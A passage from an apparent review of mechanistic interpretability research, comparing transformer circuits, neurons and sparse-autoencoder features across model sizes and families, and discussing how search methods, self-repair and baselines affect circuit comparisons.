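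Here a(i) is the activity of feature i at the attending token, and b(j) is the activity of feature j at the token it might attend to. The features' directions are u(i) and v(j), and W combines the head's query and key weights. The largest terms show which pairs of features make the head attend where it does.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the analysis recovered the two steps of induction. At "Sally", some heads copy in the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, particularly the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from what these heads could match, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that a finding from very small models holds in a commercial one, at least on this prompt. The heads match partly by meaning,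 as in the examples that Olsson and colleagues found in their 13-billion-parameter model. The mechanism was also spread over many heads, and the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of them.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the text of the right option. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing these features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one, and report that the results support the mechanism.

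The LessWrong post argues that such features cannot be the main mechanism in general, because when the question comes after the options, the model cannot know which option is right as it reads them. Some Llama 3 models still answer at least 90% of such prompts correctly on certain tasks, and the heads with the largest direct effects are nearly the same as when the question comes first. The post acknowledges, however, that the same heads could use different information in the two cases. The Claude 3.5 Haiku experiment put the question first, so both results can be correct if models use these features when they are available and something else otherwise.

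### Attribution graphs in open models

According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have worked together to replicate and extend the method. Outside researchers can now build the graphs for open models, including models of several sizes from the same family.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) analyzes circuits in Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Computing an attribution graph took seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest, with attribution limited to the 7,500 most influential features. The paper argues that models develop the ability to plan without writing out the plan as they grow. If so, studying the smallest models could reveal as little about planning as studying the smaller Chinchilla models reveals about how models choose the letter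 of a multiple-choice answer.

Other researchers have adapted the graphs to abilities that GPT-2 small does not have. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds them for Gemma-3-4b-it, a model with about 4 billion parameters that takes images and text. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses them to study what further training adds to a model that reasons step by step. In one example, the model proposes the answer 70 and then writes "Wait", as if to reconsider. In the graph, the proposed answer did not contribute meaningfully to the word "Wait".

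## Circuit differences that come from the measurement

Researchers who compare circuits between models usually extract one circuit from each. But searching the same model again, with different prompts or another method, often produces a different circuit. Researchers therefore need to know how much circuits vary between searches of a single model before they attribute a difference to the models.

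### Structural and functional differences

Two circuits differ structurally if they contain different heads, MLPs or connections, and the Jaccard overlap measures this. They differ functionally if the circuit found on one set of inputs fails on another set that the model handles well. To test for a functional difference, researchers run the model on inputs of type A, keep only the circuit they found on type B, and corrupt everything else. The result is easiest to read as a ratio:

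transfer from B to A = performance of B's circuit on A / performance of A's own circuit on A

A value near 1 means B's circuit works as well for A as A's own. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures overlap and this kind of transfer separately, because one does not determine the other.

Searches of the same model can find different circuits when the model has several ways to do the same job. Suppose two attention heads, P and Q, both copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and either is enough. A search that removes parts one at a time can drop either head but not both. It might keep Q on one sample of prompts and P on another. The two circuits differ at this step, but each works on both samples.

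### Rare and common words in five Pythia models

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured this effect by changing how common the words in a prompt were while keeping the task the same. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, so the model should repeat the target, which is the kind of copying that induction heads do. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training text, and added a control condition with words sampled in proportion to their frequency. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five models, 75 in total, using fresh prompts for each circuit.

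The search method ACDC starts with all of a model's connections and tests them one at a time, replacing the value each connection carries with the value it would carry on a corrupted prompt. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy, own condition | Circuit accuracy, other conditions |
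|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlap by about 0.37, and two circuits from the same band overlap by only 0.385. Word frequency has a statistically reliable effect on which connections the search keeps, but the effect is tiny compared with the variation between repeated searches. The circuits also work almost as well on the other conditions as on their own. A researcher with only one circuit per band could mistake the variation between searches for evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

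Makou and colleagues also found that the connections shared by the circuits from all five conditions were not enough by themselves, especially in the largest model, where they kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In the four larger models, using every connection that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap.

Another measure in the same paper starts from the connections common to all conditions, adds connections specific to one band, and compares the gain in accuracy on that band with the average gain on the others. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band itself and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97.0%. Transfer efficiency in the other models was 94.4% (1B), 96.4% (410M), 92.6% (160M) and 81.4% (70M). These figures may be less informative than they look, because the test seems to have included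 connections that several bands share, which should help on all of them. The gains equal the whole gap between the common connections and the full circuits, even though the paper also reports that connections found in only one condition add almost nothing.

The averages also hide some failures. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency in that experiment was 94% to 99%.

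The 70-million-parameter model is an exception because it is bad at the task. Even with all its parts intact, its accuracy ranges from 30.1% on the rarest band to 67.0% on the most common. The larger models score at least 92.9% on every band. Makou and colleagues suspect that the small model's lower transfer efficiency comes from a noisier search, and they leave the model out of the 99% estimate.

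To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. One cue means the model should copy from the prompt, and another means it should answer from a memorized table. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used attention heads for the first rule and MLPs for the second. In these models, the overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. A circuit for one rule scored 57.7% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers. The tests can find separate mechanisms, at least when the separation is this clean.

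Results also depend on how much of each component a researcher keeps. Many studies, including the one by Tigges and colleagues, keep or remove whole heads. ACDC keeps or removes individual connections, so a head in the circuit may have lost many of its connections. When Makou and colleagues restored every outgoing connection of the components in the common core, the core's accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A core that looks nearly complete in a study that keeps whole heads could therefore look badly incomplete in one that keeps only selected connections.

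### Different wordings of the same task

Unlike Makou and colleagues, Nainani and colleagues changed the form of the IOI prompt, by repeating both names. In the harder of their two variants, "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. On these prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference fell to 1.227, but the original circuit alone reached 3.174, a faithfulness of 2.586. New searches on the two variants recovered every head in the original circuit, with 92% overlap in connections for the easier variant and 85% for the harder one.

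Here the structure barely changed, and most heads' attention to their usual tokens stayed within 0.05 of its value on ordinary prompts. The functional test suggested a large difference, but as with the easier variant, this was a side effect of the ablation, which had hidden the repeated "Mary" from the duplicate-token heads. A transfer test can therefore mislead too, and researchers need to check which inputs the ablation has removed.

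Other wording changes affect the circuit more. Franco and colleagues traced 3,000 IOI prompts in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. According to Makou and colleagues' summary of the results, the circuits for single prompts cluster into families, and different sentence templates produce systematically different circuits in all three models. A name mover head can carry entirely different signals on two templates while serving the same general function. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one template works on another, so the differences may or may not be functional.

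Rai and colleagues ran transfer tests between versions of a task, and for some pairs, neither version's circuit worked on the other. The average overlap between versions was 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what they varied. In the copying experiment, circuits with similar overlaps mostly transferred. The two papers used different search methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an overlap of 0.4 does not show whether two circuits are interchangeable.

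### Different methods on the same task

The choice of search method can change the circuit even when the model and prompts stay the same. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used six methods to find circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small. They gave each circuit a patching score, measured with everything outside the circuit replaced by values from a corrupted prompt, and an ablation score, measured with everything outside it set to zero. On both scores, 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on the corrupted prompt.

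The circuit found with EAP-IG, the method Tigges and colleagues used, scored 1.00 on patching and 0.70 on ablation. Its 15 highest-ranked components included 9 of the 15 heads that the researchers took as the standard IOI circuit. Contextual decomposition, which follows each component's contribution forward through the model, scored 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on ablation. Its top 15 components were 12 MLPs and 3 heads, none of them in the standard circuit.

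This experiment shows that two methods can rank entirely different components as most important, even though both circuits preserve much of the behaviour. It does not establish that GPT-2 small has a second IOI circuit with no heads in common with the first, because Seth and colleagues compared only the top 15 components with the standard heads, while the scores describe the whole circuit. In their experiments on Llama and Qwen models, the same size setting kept about 70% of all components. If it kept a similar share in GPT-2 small, the circuit from contextual decomposition probably contains many of the standard heads further down its ranking.

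Models also rank differently on the two scores. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find IOI circuits in six models, and repeated the search on three samples of prompts to measure how much the circuits overlapped.

| Model | Patching score | Ablation score | Overlap between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.803 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 1.000 | 0.346 | 0.833 |
| Pythia (1.4B) | 0.914 | 0.542 | 0.896 |
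| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.812 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.879 |

Gemma's circuit ties for the best patching score but has the worst ablation score, while Phi-2's ranks fifth on patching and first on ablation. The circuit found in GPT-2 small could therefore look much more complete than Gemma's in a paper that reported only ablation, but would look no different in one that reported only patching.

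The overlaps in the table look much higher than those in the copying experiment (0.896 versus 0.385 for Pythia-1.4B), partly because of circuit size. Two random selections that each contain a share p of all parts have an expected overlap of about p / (2 − p). If the circuits contain 70% of a model's components, the overlap expected by chance is 0.54. The copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B contain only 2.8% of its connections, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.014. The observed 0.385 is far above that, and comparing it directly with 0.896 makes little sense.

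### Self-repair

Ablation scores also depend on how the rest of the model responds. In self-repair, other components compensate for an ablated one. When a head is ablated, later heads read a residual stream without its output. Some then contribute more to the right answer, and others that were lowering that answer's score lower it less.

In a hypothetical example, a name mover directly adds 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.5. Without self-repair, ablating it would leave 1.5. If the logit difference falls only to 3.0, other components have made up 1.5 of the lost 2.0, or 75%. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the backup name movers and the negative heads made up much of the loss. Makou and colleagues cite later work that calls the response of backup heads the Hydra effect.

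Self-repair can make two models look different even when their heads do the same job. Suppose a name mover head adds 2.0 to the logit difference in both models. In one model, backup heads make up 1.5 of that when the head is ablated, so the logit difference falls by only 0.5. In the other model, which has no backups, it falls by 2.0, and the head looks four times as important. Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring each head's direct contribution to the logits as well as the effect of ablating it, or by ablating the backups together with the main heads.

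Larger models might have more of this redundancy. Makou and colleagues point out that the connections common to all conditions kept 71% of the circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B, as would happen if the search had more routes to choose from in the larger model. They consider this consistent with the model having several independent pathways, but not proof that it does. To prove it, researchers would have to ablate several of the alternative circuits together.

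### Overlap between unrelated tasks

High overlap can be as misleading as low overlap. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the top 10% of heads and MLPs on each of 1,000 examples, and defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of them.

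Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find circuits for two different tasks, and the circuits had an overlap of 0.56. When they used EAP-IG and a related method, relevance patching, to find circuits for the same task, the overlap was only 0.23. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. For circuits found with relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits overlap mainly in their MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. The other three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the first token, while the other two attended to whichever tokens were relevant to the task.

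Circuits of individual MLP neurons were more task-specific than circuits of heads and MLPs, but they varied more from one example to the next. Ablating a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than ablating another task's. However, the task's circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example, compared with 89% for heads and MLPs under EAP-IG. Features from sparse autoencoders did little better in Gemma 2 2B. A claim that circuits are stable or task-specific therefore holds only for the kind of component studied.

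Li and Subramani use these results to question whether shared components indicate a shared algorithm. Their example is the 78% overlap in heads between the IOI and coloured-objects circuits in GPT-2 Medium. The objection holds for papers that report only overlap, but it is weaker in this case because Merullo and colleagues also found much less overlap with a third task and tested the shared mechanism with an intervention.

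### A between-model difference against its baseline

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small and a large model use the same IOI circuit. The researcher has matched the models' heads by function, so that their connections are comparable, and has extracted five circuits from each model with fresh prompts. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Pair of circuits | Average overlap |
|---|---|
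| Both from the small model | 0.60 |
| Both from the large model | 0.40 |
| One from each model | 0.44 |
| One from each model, for unrelated tasks | 0.12 |

The overlap of 0.44 between the two models' circuits is higher than the overlap between two circuits from the large model, so it doesn't by itself show that the models differ in more than half of their connections. If the models had the same circuit and the searches were noisier in the large one, an overlap between 0.40 and 0.60 would be unsurprising, and 0.44 is only 0.06 below the midpoint of that range. The last row rules out the possibility that the circuits resemble each other because they contain parts that every task needs.

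To judge whether 0.06 is more than noise, the researcher can pool the ten circuits, divide them into two groups of five in every possible way, and count how often the shortfall is at least as large. There are 126 such divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three circuits per model there are only ten divisions, so no result could be significant at the 5% level. For a similar reason, Makou and colleagues recommend at least five extractions for models of 1 billion parameters or more.

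The researcher next runs a functional test on the large model, keeping only the connections that match the small model's circuit and corrupting the rest. Suppose the large model's own circuits preserve 88% of its performance on fresh prompts. If the small model's circuit preserves 84%, the transfer ratio is 0.95 (84/88), and the structural difference has almost no functional effect. If it preserves only 45%, the ratio is 0.51, and the large model probably relies on something that the small model's circuit lacks, unless the ablation has cut off an input that the matched heads depend on.

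## Features that persist, split or appear as models grow

Matching features between models is harder than matching heads, because a model may represent millions of features and nobody has a complete list for any model. If a neuron in a small model responds to French text, a researcher can look for the same feature in a larger model by testing which neurons respond to French, or by looking for something that is active on the same tokens as the small model's neuron. A good match is evidence that both models represent the feature, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that the larger model lacks it.

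### Probing for known properties

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) chose more than 100 properties of text, such as a token's part of speech, the programming language of a file and a person's occupation. They then looked for neurons that track these properties in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each property from the values of at most k neurons in one layer's MLP, and lowered k from 256 to 1. If a probe with k = 1 does well, a single neuron tracks the property. If only probes with a large k do well, the model probably spreads the information over many neurons.

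They scored each probe by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the examples picked out by the probe that really have the property, and recall is the share of the examples with the property that the probe picks out. On average, larger models represented properties with fewer neurons, but the pattern varied between properties.

| Pattern as models grow | Example | Evidence |
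|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | part of speech, compound words such as "social security" | probes need similar numbers of neurons at every size |
| Appears | facts about people | single neurons track these only in large enough models |
| Splits | text in capital letters | proposed explanation, not traced between models |

Gurnee and colleagues hypothesized that models learn features in order of how much each one reduces the loss. Small models would learn the most useful features and larger models would also learn less useful ones, which would explain why some features persist as models grow and others appear. The smallest models also seemed to represent some of the simplest text properties with fewer neurons than larger models did, so they proposed that features split. A larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet, rather than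 one for all text in capitals. They suggested testing this by predicting a coarse neuron's activity from the sum of a few finer ones, but left the test to later work.

In these results, a feature "appears" when it gets its own neuron, but the smaller model may already represent the same property with several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each respond to "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" from other text almost perfectly. A probe limited to one neuron would have separated it much less well.

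The probes' results also depend on how the researchers define their categories. In Pythia-6.9B, a search for verbs found a neuron that responds to most verbs but not to passive ones, and a search for passive verbs found one that also responds to some neighbouring words. If a model has a separate neuron for each of several sports, a probe for athletes needs all of them. A low score for one neuron can mean that the feature is absent, that the model spreads it over several neurons, or that the model divides the concept differently than the researchers do.

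Even a neuron that persists can become less important in a larger model. Setting a French neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. Doing the same in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2%. The small model has about 12,000 MLP neurons and the large one about 524,000, so the large model probably has other neurons that carry some of the same information.

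### Neurons that recur between random seeds

Before attributing a missing neuron to model size, researchers need to know how often neurons recur across models of the same size. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 small models trained from different random seeds, and did the same for GPT-2 Medium. They recorded every neuron's activity on each of the same 100 million tokens.

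For neuron i in one model and neuron j in another, let r(i, j) be the correlation between their activities. The best match for i is the neuron with the highest r(i, j). This maximum needs a baseline, because GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, and the best of so many candidates will correlate with i to some extent by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons in place of the neurons themselves, which gives correlations b(i, j). They defined

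excess(i) = average over the other models of [max over j of r(i, j) − max over j of b(i, j)]

If the best matches for a neuron had an average correlation of 0.86 and the best random mixtures averaged 0.25, the excess would be 0.61. Gurnee and colleagues would call this neuron universal because its excess is above 0.5, though they noted that there is no principled threshold.

| Model | Parameters | Universal neurons |
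|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 1.26% |
| GPT-2 Medium | about 350 million | 1.23% |

These figures suggest that the share might fall as models grow, a possibility Gurnee and colleagues raise but leave open. Pythia-160M casts doubt on this, since it is close in size to GPT-2 small but has the same share as GPT-2 Medium. More importantly, at least 95% of the neurons in each model had no close counterpart in models that differed only in their seed, so failing to find a GPT-2 small neuron in a larger model is very weak evidence about the effect of size.

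Only a small share of neurons are universal, but most of those have clear meanings. Many respond to one word, and others to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property or a topic. For 18 of the 26 letters, GPT-2 Medium has a universal neuron that responds most to the letter itself and less to tokens that begin with it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up with five newly trained models, reports that more than 80% of universal neurons remain universal at later training snapshots, and that ablating them significantly raises the loss.

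Gurnee and colleagues also classified neurons by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years, and suppression neurons lower them. In all five GPT-2 Medium models, prediction neurons became more common after the middle layers, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Entropy neurons have almost no direct effect on which token scores highest, but they raise or lower the model's certainty. Other researchers have since reported entropy neurons in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

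In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In the early layers, they found many neurons that detect particular tokens or short phrases, and many that were never active on a large, varied collection of text. These results describe types of neuron and where they occur, so they can hold across model sizes even if most individual neurons have no counterpart in other models. Much the same is true of name mover heads in the indirect-object circuit.

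### Disagreement between two SAEs on one model

Single neurons often mix unrelated meanings, so later studies mostly match features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. But SAEs are also trained networks, and two SAEs trained on the same language model can differ. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's earlier finding that SAEs disagree on most features even when only the random seed differs.

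The number of features in the SAE also affects which features a comparison finds. As an SAE grows, a broad feature such as "animals" can split into several narrower ones, even though the language model hasn't changed. Researchers call this feature splitting. A comparison that uses a larger SAE for the larger model can therefore show splitting that comes from the SAE. A feature can also seem new in the larger model because the smaller model's SAE had no room for it.

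Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the disagreement is more orderly than it looks. They assume that a model's internal vector for a text x is a sum of basic features,

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where each a is a fixed direction and each z is how active that feature is. Only a few are active for any one text. Under this assumption and some conditions on the data, they prove that an SAE too small to hold all M features recovers the most common ones first, and that larger SAEs add progressively rarer ones. The intuition is that a combined feature such as "tree beside a pavement" saves space only as long as trees and pavements always occur together. Describing a tree on its own would take an additional feature to cancel the pavement, so separate features are more economical.

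Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector instead of predicting the next token. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for an older method of finding directions. Some broad features disappeared in SAEs of intermediate size and came back in larger ones, so a researcher with only one intermediate SAE could easily have concluded that the model lacked those features.

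In 2025, Anthropic reported that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This suggests that larger models rely more on language-independent concepts, so some features may merge as models grow while others split. However, each model had its own set of learned features, and how those features divide up a concept affects how many are active in both languages. The result would be more secure if it held for several sets of features of different sizes in each model.

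### Comparing whole feature spaces

Even if two SAEs have different features, they might arrange related features in a similar way. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired each feature in one model's SAE with the feature in the other's whose activity was most highly correlated with it. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most strongly activating tokens had no word in common, and cases where several features matched the same one. This left 10% to 30% of the pairs in most comparisons.

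They then compared the directions of the remaining features using two measures:

- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the combinations of dimensions that correlate best between the two models, and averages those correlations. A high score means that a linear map can line up much of the two spaces.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every two features in each model and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists. A high score means that features that are close together in one model are also close together in the other.

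The baseline was the average score after pairing the same features at random.

| Models compared | Layers | SVCCA, matched | SVCCA, random | RSA, matched | RSA, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B | 11 and 21 | 0.70 | 0.009 | 0.195 | 0.0004 |
| Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version | 12 and 12 | 0.84 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |

The comparison with the instruction-tuned version is useful because the two models share most of their training. The 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models score only somewhat lower than that pair. Their RSA score is far above chance but still low, so the two spaces are less alike in their detailed distances than in their main dimensions. Middle layers matched best, and the first layer never scored reliably above chance.

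These scores cover only the features that passed the filters, which already required a good match. They are not evidence that 70% of the two models' features are the same, or that the discarded features are unique to one model. Only about half of the pairs passed between Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version, although instruction tuning is unlikely to have replaced half of the model's features.

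Lan and colleagues also trained their own SAEs for the small Pythia models. Only 2% to 4% of pairs from these SAEs passed the filters, compared with 20% to 30% for publicly available SAEs. The researchers attribute the gap to training, since their SAEs used 100 million tokens and the public Pythia ones about 8 billion. SAE quality can thus change the share of matched features roughly tenfold.

Groups of features with related meanings often matched well between models. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 emotion features had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the pairs within the group were shuffled. Country features scored 0.72, compared with 0.14 for shuffled pairs. But when Lan and colleagues compared Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, country features scored 0.39 against 0.17 for shuffled pairs, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). That group had only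 21 features, so the test may have been too weak to detect a real similarity.

Matching features can also be misleading. Lan and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs find interpretable features even in models with random weights, though mostly simple ones that respond to a single token. Two models can therefore have matching features for a common word just because they processed the same text. Matches between more abstract features, such as those for emotions, are better evidence that both models learned something similar.

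### Stitching two models together

If two models represent the same features as directions, a simple map should be able to translate one model's internal values into the other's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained such maps between the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. For a vector h from the smaller model, the map is

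T(h) = hP + b

where P is a matrix and b is a vector. This is called an affine map, and it can rotate, stretch and shift the space but cannot bend it. A second map goes from the larger model to the smaller one. The researchers trained both to minimize the squared error on the same text, with a penalty if going to the other model and back did not return the original vector.

To test a map, the researchers ran the early layers of one model, used the map to translate the output, and fed the result into the later layers of the other model to get a prediction. The table gives the average loss, which is lower for better predictions.

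| Models | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller | Larger to smaller and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues consider these losses close to those of the original models and take them as support for weak universality. This seems fair for GPT-2, where the combination of GPT-2 small's early layers with GPT-2 Medium's later ones predicts about as well as GPT-2 small alone. The Gemma result is less impressive, because the combination that ends in the 9-billion-parameter model does worse than either model by itself. Its loss is 0.92 higher than the larger model's, so it typically gives the correct token only about 40% of the probability that the larger model would. With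 one pair per family, we can't tell whether the maps get worse with size or Gemma is just harder to map.

### What the maps preserve

Researchers can also use the maps to apply the smaller model's SAE to the larger model. One map converts the larger model's vector into the smaller model's space, the SAE processes it, and another map converts the result back. Both models are then described with the same dictionary of features, so differences between separately trained SAEs no longer affect the comparison. For Gemma, the share of the variation that the SAE failed to explain rose from 0.21 in the smaller model to 0.42 in the larger one. Some loss was inevitable because the smaller model's vectors have 2,304 dimensions and the larger model's have 3,584, so the transferred SAE cannot represent anything outside a 2,304-dimensional part of the larger space.

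The transferred SAE was still a good starting point for further training. In Pythia-160M, training from it took 30% to 50% less computation to reach a high level of explained variation than training from scratch, even counting the computation used for the map. Its features also changed direction less during training than randomly initialized ones. This suggests that many of the smaller model's features were already close to useful directions in the larger model, although the saving in computation doesn't show how many.

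Chen and colleagues found that probes trained on Pythia-70M transferred well to Pythia-160M. On average across eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller model's full internal vectors was about as accurate on translated vectors from the larger model as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Probes based on a few SAE features also did much better than chance on most tasks without retraining. After retraining, they did nearly as well as probes trained on the larger model's own features.

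Steering vectors gave more mixed results. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal values that researchers strengthen to change what the model writes. Chen and colleagues made vectors that cause a Gemma 2 model to answer in a given language, mapped them between the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and tested them on 163 prompts that did not ask for that language. For some languages, the mapped vector worked about as well as one made for the target model, but for others it hardly worked. It tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. A language vector may fail to transfer because the mapping was trained on too little text in that language, so a failure is not evidence that the target model has no direction for it.

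Chen and colleagues also compared how structural and semantic features transferred from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 Medium. They had another language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, so "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed features that were active in every version, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, as structural, and all others, such as one for food, as semantic.

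For each feature, Chen and colleagues multiplied its activity by its direct effect on the next token's score, then correlated this product in GPT-2 Small with the same product in GPT-2 Medium after the transfer. Most structural features transferred fairly well. Many semantic features transferred very well, but many others transferred very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the features for the structure of language stay similar.

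This fits the probing results in Pythia, where part-of-speech features stayed much the same and factual features changed with size. However, a feature that is active on most text would also count as structural under this test, and common features are easier for a map to learn, so frequency may explain part of the difference. The researchers acknowledge that the classification is noisy and that their measure of transfer is only a correlation.

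The evidence is stronger for a few features with known roles. Two entropy features from GPT-2 small kept their characteristic properties after transfer to GPT-2 Medium. Another feature in GPT-2 small makes a later attention head attend to the first token, which effectively switches the head off. After transfer, removing this feature's contribution to a head in GPT-2 Medium reduced that head's attention to the first token, so the feature had the same effect there. Unexpectedly, the feature also decreased another head's attention to the first token. A feature can thus keep its role in a larger model and take on a new one, which a comparison of activations alone would miss.

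### One dictionary for several models

Another way to reduce disagreement between SAEs is to train a single one for several models. Ognev and colleagues did this for four models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. The four models share one list of features, but each has its own encoder, which turns its internal values into feature activities, and its own decoder, which turns them back. Because the models divide text into different tokens, the researchers compared them only at points where all four had read the same text.

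The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' internal values as a separate SAE for each model did. Of each model's 128 most active features at the same point in the text, an average of 59 were common to all four models. Feature activity correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models with the shared SAE as it did with separate SAEs whose features the researchers matched afterwards. Both comparisons used the same language models, so much of the apparent disagreement between the models came from using separate SAEs.

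The training explains some of this agreement, because it rewards the SAE for reconstructing one model's values from another model's feature activities. A better test is how well the features fit a model that wasn't used to learn them. Ognev and colleagues trained the shared SAE on three of the models, froze the list of features, and trained only an encoder and a decoder for the fourth. When they used the other three models to determine which features were active at each point, the shared SAE still explained 94% to 96% as much of the fourth model's variation as that model's own SAE did. They repeated the experiment with each model left out in turn.

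The same inputs can activate a feature in two models even if the feature affects their outputs differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each feature's description matched what activates the feature, and these scores had an average correlation of about 0.9 between models. When they scored how well the description matched the feature's effect on the output, the correlation was only 0.37 or 0.46, depending on how they chose the descriptions. They call the functional alignment partial. They compared models of similar size from different families and did not test larger ones. Training the same kind of SAE on a 1-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model from one family would show more directly which features appear with size, provided that researchers also compared it with an SAE trained on two 1-billion-parameter models that differ only in their seed.

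## Model family and attention design compared with size

Llama 3.1 8B has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but it was also trained on different text, splits words into different tokens and computes attention differently. If a finding from GPT-2 small fails in Llama, any of these differences could be responsible. A finding can also fail in a model of similar size, as the finding about duplicate-token heads did in Pythia-160M. To separate the causes, researchers need to compare models of several sizes from one family and models of similar size from different families.

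### A yes-or-no comparison task in six models

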